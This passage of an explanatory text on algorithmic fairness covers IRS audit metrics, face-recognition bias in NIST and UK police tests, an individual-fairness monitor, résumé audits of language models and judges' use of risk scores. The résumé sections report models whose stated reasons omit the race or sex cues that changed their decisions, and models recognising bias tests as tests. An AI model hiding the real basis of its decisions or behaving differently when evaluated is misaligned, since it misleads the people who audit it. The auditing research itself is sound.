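The IRS's main measure of success also has a labeling problem. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the IRS tries to keep down the share of audits that lead to no change in tax. If a taxpayer doesn't answer audit letters, the IRS usually disallows the claim and counts the audit as one that found a change, even though the claim may have been valid. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may keep choosing the kinds of taxpayers who don't answer letters, whether or not they owe anything. GAO recommended calculating the measure without these cases, and in January 2025 the IRS said it planned to include such a figure in its June review.

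## Face recognition: groups missing from the training data

The best-known failures in face recognition probably came from training collections with too few pictures of some groups, the same fault as in the smile detector. Labels cause less trouble here than at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer. The hospital had records on thousands of Black patients, and more records would not have helped as long as the algorithm was predicting cost.

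### Why the smaller group gets the worse model

Developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible on average. Suppose a program has to guess people's sex from 1,000 photographs, 950 of people in group A and 50 of people in group B, the same proportions as in the population. Training has narrowed the options to two versions of the program.

| | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Errors with 950 A and 50 B | Errors with 500 of each |
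|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2% | 30% | 34 | 160 |
| Version 2 | 4% | 10% | 43 | 70 |

Training selects version 1 because it makes fewer errors in total, even though it gets three in ten people in group B wrong. If the sample had equal numbers from each group, training would select version 2. The original sample matched the population exactly, but averaging gave group B very little weight.

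Having fewer examples also makes what the model learns about group B less certain. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, so with 9,500 pictures of A and 500 of B, the error is about 4.4 times as large for B. For this reason, Suresh and Guttag expect a model to be less reliable for a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, even when the sample is representative.

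Collecting more pictures of everyone in the same proportions reduces the uncertainty, but even a million pictures would not change the choice between versions 1 and 2. To change it, a developer has to give group B extra weight or use a model flexible enough to handle both groups' faces well.

The same problem occurs in speech recognition and in recognizing things other than faces. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a program trained on ImageNet recognized bridegrooms less well in pictures from Pakistan and India than in Western ones. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, describe speech recognition that makes more errors with dialects scarce in its training data.

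### Gender Shades and the benchmarks before it

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a person's sex from a photograph. Their test set of portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries was roughly balanced by sex and skin type. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, and all three did worst on darker-skinned women.

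After the three companies released new versions, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two more companies.

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% |

So the gap could largely be repaired within about a year. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates like those in the first audit, which suggests that the audit prompted the other companies to improve. It's harder to tell how much of the improvement came from better training data, because Microsoft said it had both expanded its data and improved its classifier, and by then the companies knew what kind of test to expect.

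Before 2018, developers had checked such programs on standard benchmarks and found little wrong. Suresh and Guttag point out that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4 percent of the pictures in one common benchmark, Adience, and 4.4 percent in another, IJB-A. Suppose a program misclassifies 35 percent of darker-skinned women and 1 percent of everyone else. On a benchmark with IJB-A's proportions, its developer could still report 97.5 percent accuracy. Reporting the error rate for each group separately would have exposed the problem, provided the benchmark had enough pictures of each group.

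### False matches, missed matches and the threshold

*Gender Shades* tested programs that classify faces, but police mostly want programs that identify people. A recognition program gives any two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can report a match between photographs of two different people (a false match) or score two photographs of the same person too low (a missed match). Training shapes the scores. The threshold is a policy choice by the system's owner, as Grother explains in slides on face-recognition testing.

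*FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with tables last updated in March 2025, traces the two errors to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on picture quality. Pictures lose detail in dark faces when there is too little light and in fair faces when there is too much, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or very short people at a bad angle. Better photography can fix these problems. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. NIST names underrepresentation in the training data as a possible cause. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group may be poor at telling that group's members apart.

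A small difference in average scores between groups can produce a large difference in false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and average 40 in group A and 45 in group B. With a threshold of 70, the program produces 135 false matches per 100,000 comparisons in A and 621 in B, or 4.6 times as many. Raising the threshold to 80 cuts these to about 3 and 23, but increases the ratio to more than seven. Whether the higher threshold makes the program fairer depends on whether fairness is measured by the ratio or the difference between the two rates.

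NIST's first large study of the subject, in 2019, covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. Some algorithms from Asian developers lacked the large gap in error rates between Asian and white faces that was common elsewhere. This suggests that training data contributed to the gap, although NIST did not examine what the developers had trained on. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reported that false matches in database searches were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm. It also reported that the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were among the most accurate, so greater fairness did not require lower accuracy.

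The industry has objected that the error rates being compared are often very small. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives the example of an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1 percent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. That may well be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but a database search makes many comparisons. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through 180,000 similar people has about a 16 percent chance of at least one false match. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is about 2 percent. This calculation treats the search as a series of separate comparisons, but NIST warns that some algorithms don't work that way, so testers need to measure searches directly.

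### The UK police database

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds roughly 19 million custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published a test of the Cognitec algorithm behind these searches. The test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 custody pictures, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. Testers ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture in the test database and 3,914 for people who did not.

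With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A program with no threshold also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, so the laboratory tried five thresholds.

| Threshold | False matches: White | Asian | Black | Missed matches: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
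| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm found 99 percent of the people who were in the database, and did so about equally well in every group. But searches for Black people who were not in the database produced a false match more than a hundred times as often as searches for white people. Nearly all of these false matches were for Black women, whose rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the algorithm missed Black people most often, with miss rates of 17 percent for Black men and 10 percent for Black women. Of the five thresholds, 0.85 comes closest to equalized odds, though changing the threshold does not change what the algorithm learned in training.

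A false match in these searches harms someone in the database who resembles the suspect, usually a person of the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory therefore looked at whom police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4 percent. When the testers reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, the share fell to 9 percent for Black women and rose to 29 percent for white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But Black women account for about 1 percent of those arrests and white men for 69 percent, so the bias remains. The bias could be smaller in practice if the real database holds fewer pictures of Black women to match wrongly.

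The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reported that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the setting police use, and that it is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not specify the setting. In the table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach about 99 percent, and these are the thresholds with large gaps between groups in false matches.

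According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs had already raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, but they reversed the change a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. We can't tell from this drop how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, even the highest threshold kept 92 percent of correct matches, but police probably lost a larger share, because blurred images from security cameras score lower than volunteers' portraits.

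The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), testers ran it on the same photographs and found a range of thresholds at which it made no errors of either kind for any group. Outside that range, gaps between groups returned. At a threshold high enough to miss 5 percent of people overall, it missed nearly 10 percent of Black women and under 5 percent of Black men. The evaluation doesn't establish why the algorithm was better, so better training data may be only part of the reason. Cognitec told Biometric Update, for *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that upgrades since the version in police use had greatly reduced bias, so some of the unfairness may have persisted because that version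 wasn't updated.

Oversight was also slow. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In November 2026, the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

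### Clear photographs and street cameras

The inspectors also found officers searching with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces, but Idemia's perfect result came from sharp photographs with generally good poses. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that police may have to change the threshold, which could take an algorithm out of the range where it treats every group alike.

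The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the system recognized volunteers on the watchlist in 89 percent of their passes. The rate ranged from 84 to 93 percent depending on the place and day, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups. Every day of filming was bright and sunny.

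The laboratory judged the system equitable at 55 but not at 50, where false alerts differed significantly between groups. At 55, only three volunteers set off a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000, ten times the larger of the two realistic sizes the laboratory considered. None of the three was white, which would happen by chance about one time in five. A test with so few errors can't distinguish a fair system from a moderately unfair one. But the laboratory put the false alert rate for a watchlist of 18,000 at about one in 5,700, so any gap between groups would affect few of the people who walk past.

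### Accurate but unfair use

Some critics think error rates are not the main problem. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". Police could use even a perfect system to track people without good reason, or to check some groups more than others. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), again citing the Guardian, reports that people from ethnic minorities were 24 percent of those officers scanned with their phones in 2025, but 7 percent of the local population and 11 percent of those arrested. The force scanned only 271 people, and the comparison can't show whether officers had good reasons in each case. But no test of the algorithm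 would have revealed the disparity, because it arose before the algorithm received a picture.

The objection is right that accuracy alone doesn't justify using face recognition, but the accuracy gap is still harmful. The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, called the results for the national database evidence of a "concerning in-built bias" in a tool that police had deployed without adequate safeguards. An innocent person whom the software wrongly selects has a complaint even if the police had every right to run the search, and a stronger one if officers trust the match too much. In November 2026 the government announced plans that could address both the objection and this complaint. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (Home Office, 2026) proposes specific legal powers and duties for police who use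 the technology, and an independent body to enforce standards.

The two harms also multiply. If officers scan innocent people in one group three times as often as in another, and each scan is twice as likely to produce a false match, that group suffers six times as many false matches per person. Making the software equally accurate for both groups would reduce the ratio to three, and only a change in whom officers scan would reduce it further.

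## Checking the system itself: an admissions monitor and matched résumés

Group error rates showed that the police algorithm wrongly picked out Black women more often than other people, but they cannot show whether a system treated a particular person unfairly. Biewer and colleagues built a monitor that checks one person's result at a time by comparing it with the results that similar people would get.

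The example is an imaginary university that scores applicants to its computer science PhD program using three facts: their last university's position in an official ranking, their grade average and their standardized test result. An employee, Unica, rejects everyone who scores below a threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score. With 4,096 applicants, she needs help deciding which scores to question.

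### A limit that depends on distance

The monitor builds on Dwork and colleagues' rule for individual fairness, a Lipschitz condition that limits the gap between two outputs to L times the distance between the inputs. Biewer and colleagues see three weaknesses in this rule. It covers every possible input, including records that no real person would have. Unica couldn't check it while the system is in use, because she would have to compare each applicant with every possible record. And the rule applies the same ratio, L, to small and large distances.

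An invented hiring system illustrates the last weakness. Each applicant has five marks between 0 and 1, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and skills. The system converts each mark into at most 0.2 points and adds them up. John has 0.20 for skills and 0.5 for each of the other four marks, which earn him 0.12 points each. Synthia is a made-up applicant with the same marks, except that her skill mark is 0.19. The job requires a minimum level of skills, so the points for skills rise by a small step at that level. John's skills earn 0.05 points, while Synthia's earn 0.02.

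The distance between two records is the square root of the average squared difference between their marks. For John and Synthia it is 0.01/√5, or about 0.0045. Their scores differ by 0.03, about 6.7 times that distance. Biewer and colleagues consider such a small difference in scores fair, so L must be at least 6.7.

A second version of the system has a much bigger step. John gets 0.19 points for his skills, while Synclair, another made-up applicant, has a skill mark of 0.13 and gets 0.01. Biewer and colleagues consider this step unfair, but the Lipschitz condition allows it because Synclair's record is also further from John's.

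Their replacement, func-fairness, lets the designer choose a function f that sets the limit for each distance:

d_out(P(x), P(y)) ≤ f(d_in(x, y))

Here x is an actual applicant and y is any possible record. In the example, f(d) is 0.001 + 8d for distances up to 0.01, 0.001 + 4d for distances up to 0.1, and 0.001 + 2d beyond that.

| | John and Synthia, first version | John and Synclair, second version |
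|---|---|---|
| Skill marks | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.20 and 0.13 |
| Total scores | 0.53 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.49 |
| Distance between records | 0.0045 | 0.0313 |
| Gap between scores | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Largest gap that L allows | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Largest gap that f allows | 0.037 | 0.126 |

So f permits the small step and forbids the large one. Biewer and colleagues offer this f only as an illustration. Oddly, the largest score difference it allows drops from 0.081 to 0.045 when the distance between two records rises from 0.010 to 0.011. A designer could smooth out the drop, but it shows that even a simple f can have unintended effects.

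### How the monitor searches for a counterpart

The monitor compares each real applicant with invented ones. Biewer and colleagues decided against comparing real applicants only with each other, because the monitor would then detect unfairness to an applicant only if someone suitable for comparison happened to apply in the same year.

For each pair of records, the monitor calculates a fairness score, which is the gap that f allows minus the actual gap. For John and Synclair, this is 0.126 − 0.18, or about −0.054. The search for the lowest score works as follows:

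1. The monitor starts with a copy of the applicant's own record.
2. It changes the copy, runs the new version through the scoring system and calculates the fairness score.
3. If the fairness score is lower than before, the monitor continues from the new version. If it is higher, the monitor sometimes continues from there anyway, but less often the larger the increase. This keeps the search from getting stuck at the first low point it reaches.
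4. When time runs out, the monitor returns the lowest fairness score it found, together with the invented counterpart and the counterpart's output.

The monitor also divides the fairness score by the allowed gap so users can compare results. John's result becomes −0.43, which means the gap is 43 percent larger than f allows. The best possible result is 1. The monitor has to run the scoring system many times but doesn't need access to its inner workings.

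At the imaginary university, three of the 4,096 applicants get negative fairness scores. One of them, Alexa, has a PhD score low enough for rejection. Her counterpart would pass, although his record differs from hers only in the university, which ranks one place below hers. Unica finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of color, while most at the counterpart's are not. Another applicant has an average score, while his counterpart's is much lower. Unica sees that the applicant has poor grades and got 13 percent on the test, so she rejects him. In both cases the monitor reported that two outputs were too far apart, and Unica had to work out which was wrong.

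### What a fairness score proves

A negative fairness score comes with two records whose outputs differ by more than f allows. Anyone can run both records again to confirm the violation. A positive score means only that the monitor found no such pair before time ran out, so such a pair may still exist. Biewer and colleagues worry that users will take a positive score as proof of fairness and trust the system too much.

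Even a proven violation depends on the rule that somebody chose. Suppose the designer of the hiring example had measured the distance between two records by their largest difference in any one mark. John and Synclair would then be 0.07 apart, f would allow a gap of 0.281, and their result would be positive. Biewer and colleagues call the choice of distances and f an open research problem. They assign moral responsibility for it to developers and to those who can enforce good choices, such as government authorities and certifiers.

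The monitor's authors say it also covers only unfairness that the system introduces, not the other four sources in their chain: the world, the input data, the interpretation of the output and the human decision. It doesn't compare groups, although the authors suggest keeping its results to see whether some groups get negative scores more often. It looks only for similar people whom the system treats differently, so a system that gave every applicant the same score, however different they were, would get a perfect result.

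Biewer and colleagues present the monitor as a toy example that is not ready for real use. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) argue that later monitoring tools still have critical shortcomings for high-stakes decisions. Their tool adds conditional probabilities, which group tests such as equalized odds require, and displays intermediate values while the monitored system runs.

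### Matched résumés

Researchers can avoid the problem of choosing a distance by comparing two records that differ only in something that should not matter. Economists did this with human employers long before anyone tried it on software. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago for a study published in 2004, and résumés with typically white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

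The same method works on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which some employers use to screen applicants. In the monitor's terms, the distance between two résumés that differ only in the name is zero, so any difference in the result counts against the model. Nobody has to judge how similar two applicants' experience is. But the test covers only the details researchers think to change.

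Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that such tests were too simple. They took real résumés of IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Each model saw one version at a time and decided whether to interview the candidate. In four models whose internals are public, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was at most about 2 percentage points.

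Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap rose to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B and was 6 to 9 points in the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these gaps favored Black candidates. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

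The gaps were hard to predict. They disappeared when the commercial models had to give reasons before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The praise for diversity in Meta's text does not seem to explain the direction of the gaps, because removing those passages made little difference and descriptions of General Motors and Palantir led to gaps in the same direction.

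Some of the increase may be due to stricter selection. In the simple test, the open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, so few were close to the cutoff. Suppose a model's internal scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and some names add two points. With a cutoff of 35, the model accepts 93.3 percent of candidates without the bonus and 95.5 percent with it. With a cutoff of 50, it accepts 50 percent and 57.9 percent. The same preference therefore produces a gap of about two percentage points at the lower cutoff and eight at the higher one. Mistral Small's acceptance rate fell from 87 percent in the simple test to 40 percent in the realistic one, so the simple test may have hidden a preference that was already there.

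### Instructions and explanations

Every prompt in these tests included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another asked the model to check its hidden assumptions. The other two warned against favoring historically disadvantaged groups as well as against penalizing them. The reported gaps are averages over all four, so they measure the bias that remained despite the instructions. Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked, but those studies used simple prompts.

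The models' explanations didn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. In one case, the model evaluated a military IT specialist's résumé under two names. It accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable skills, and rejected "Todd Baker", citing among other reasons that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Both times, it also commented that the résumé's format could be better.

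*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused these résumés on seven models and automated the search for relevant details. One language model reads a sample of the résumés and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. The program then creates versions with and without each attribute, counts how often the decision changes in each direction, and checks whether the tested model cited the attribute as a reason. The search found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favor of Black and female candidates, and the models rarely cited race or gender as a reason. It also found that one model favored candidates who spoke Spanish, an effect the earlier study had not looked for.

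In many other cases, however, the models' explanations did refer to the attribute, though Arcuschin and colleagues counted any reference, even a statement that the attribute was not a factor. An employer might therefore catch some biased decisions by reading a model's explanations, but can't rely on doing so.

### Changing the model's internals

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and sex from inside the model. When a language model processes a text, each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They fed the model texts about white and Black people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, along which activations vary with race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

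They then changed the activations while the model read a résumé:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here *v* is the original list of numbers, *v* · *u* is its position along the race direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about white people average 3 on this scale and texts about Black people average 1, the edit moves every résumé to 2 and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from short, artificial texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It worked even when the résumés left out the name and instead mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Without the edit, the models favored candidates from the historically Black universities, which deleting names from applications would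 not have prevented.

The edit had side effects, which differed between models.

| Model | Change in general knowledge test, in points | Acceptance rate before the edit | Acceptance rate after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates in the realistic test mainly to removing bias. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. If one group's acceptance rate was 12 points higher, raising the other group's rate to match would increase the overall rate by 6 points, but the overall rate rose by 13.5. The edit apparently made this model more lenient towards everyone.

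An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit the model's activations, so the provider would have to. The study also covered only two races and two sexes, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), a later paper on similar edits, warns that the method does not certify a model as fair and that someone could use it to increase bias.

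### Which groups newer models favor

Gao and colleagues tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 points and male names by 1.9. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear racial gap. Most of the newer models also favored female names, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender. The researchers describe the change as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation includes only one model.

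These averages understate how often the name mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to the two résumés in 1,396 pairs, favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The 2.1-point gap reflects only the difference between these two counts. Every newer model, including those with no clear gap, gave different answers within at least 547 pairs. Some of these differences may be due to a particular name rather than race, but they still violate individual fairness.

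The direction of the bias differs in other audits. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models with differently worded job advertisements. Assertive, stereotypically masculine wording lowered women's scores, and wording with coded hints of exclusion lowered non-white candidates' scores. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group.

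Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that changing names had hardly any effect. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and emergency care to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, results for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. When the models ranked several candidates, being listed first mattered at least as much as any group difference.

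Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can recognize a careless bias test. When asked to rank four identical résumés with different names, the models always returned a tie. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Such a test reveals little about how a model ranks real candidates, who are never identical. The researchers therefore also used résumés of varying quality and rotated the names among them. The models then volunteered that it was a bias test only 2 percent of the time, and still showed no clear preference for any group.

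This is good evidence that recent models have little name bias in simple conditions. But the prompts were minimal, without the company descriptions and strict selection that brought out the gaps in 2025. The test also used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision. Stating a person's group may have a stronger effect than using a name that suggests it. An employer would need to test its own model with its own prompts, and repeat the test when either changes.

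### Where the preferences come from

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of ordinary text, then on selected examples of good answers. This second stage is called post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, using profiles that stated the candidate's group. After post-training, models chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In past experiments, human employers gave disabled applicants 41 percent fewer positive responses, a much larger penalty than the models showed.

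In ten models that could be compared directly, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. This may be partly because the models' choices became less random. Before post-training they hardly took qualifications into account, and afterwards they gave them three to five times as much weight. That does not explain why disability was treated differently, but the training data might. In the safety examples for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, passages about how people perceive or treat a group discussed disability 22 percent less often than gender and 33 percent less often than race.

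*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten models before and after post-training, but found that the change in racial preferences came almost entirely from two of them. The change for older applicants was more consistent. Post-training lowered their chances of being chosen by 3.6 points on average, and in eight of the ten models. However, this result depends on graduation dates, which are a less clean signal than names because, if two profiles list the same jobs, the person who graduated 20 years earlier may seem to have progressed more slowly.

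Bone and colleagues also found that the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over for a rival rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is not unfair in itself. But after post-training the share was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. An older applicant whom a human recruiter at one firm rejects because of age may have better luck at the next. If both firms follow the advice of similar models, the second is likely to reject the applicant for the same reason, and neither firm would discover this by testing only its own model.

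## Judges and recruiters who act on a system's output

A fair score can still lead to an unfair decision if a judge or recruiter misreads it, or understands it but decides unfairly anyway. The risk score that Kentucky courts used from March 2011 to mid-2013 helps to show the difference between these two problems. It used a twelve-question checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist, in which a pending case added seven points and a prior violent conviction only one. A court officer told judges by phone whether the defendant was at low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more), but judges did not see the total.

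Suppose Frank has a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2), no settled address (2) and no means of support (1). His 14 points make him high risk, although he has no history of violence. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "dangerous" has misread the output, and a better explanation of the label might help. Explaining the labels would not change the decisions of a judge who already understands them but demands money bail from Black defendants at moderate risk and releases white ones without it.

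### Bail in Kentucky

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The method of calculating risk scores stayed the same, so the economist Alex Albright could study the effect of adding a recommendation to the score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) compares decisions before and after the law, using high-risk defendants as the control group.

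Before the law, judges released about 31 percent of defendants without money bail. The law raised the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points. The recommendation may not account for the whole increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright (2025), a revision of the paper, estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. For defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30 to 40 percent more likely.

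Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, people may blame the judge, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

P_m × C_m > P_d × C_d

Here P_m is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released, and C_m is the damage that would do to the judge's reputation. P_d is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and C_d is the downside for the judge of jailing someone. Suppose P_m is 20 percent, C_m is 3, P_d is 50 percent and C_d is 1. The left side is then 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If an official recommendation reduces the blame the judge would face, lowering C_m from 3 to 2, the left side falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant's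 risk has not changed.

Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk points, which supports this explanation in particular. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, so they learned nothing new about the danger from the recommendation.

But the benefits were unequal. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants in the low- and moderate-risk groups about equally. Afterwards, white defendants in those groups were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail. Across all risk levels, the gap was 9.3 points. If judges had followed the recommendation exactly and set money bail only for high-risk defendants, a gap of 3.3 points would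 have remained, because Black defendants more often had high scores.

This could happen even if no individual judge overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants. Suppose one judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and releases 60 percent of each group. Another sees 50 of each and releases 40 percent of each group. Together they release 74 of 140 white defendants (53 percent) and 26 of 60 Black defendants (43 percent). Black defendants have a lower chance of release overall because most of them live where the stricter judge works.

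Most of the Kentucky difference seems to have come from differences in how judges responded to the recommendation. When Albright allowed for these, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response was 4.1 points weaker for every additional 10 points in the Black share of the judge's defendants. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect less political protection from the recommendation. But the relationship between the Black share and the judge's response is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so other differences between counties could be responsible.

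### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia had introduced similar advice statewide in 2002, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Its sentencing commission built a checklist that predicted new felony convictions among people convicted of drug offenses, theft or fraud. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was checked on the judge's paperwork. For everyone else, the box stayed empty and the usual sentencing guidelines applied.

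*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above and just below the risk-score cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer, so judges clearly paid attention to the tool's output. But the paper also compared defendants eligible and ineligible for the assessment, before and after 2002, and found no net change in incarceration and no robust evidence of less reoffending.

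Judges followed the recommendation for only 44 percent of the people who received it. The lack of net change implies that they became harsher towards people without a checked box, although an empty box was not a recommendation to jail anyone. A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent.

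Judges may have misread the absence of a warning in the paperwork as reassurance. Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, as several judges suggested in interviews. Both explanations predict the same sentences, so sentencing data alone cannot show which is right.

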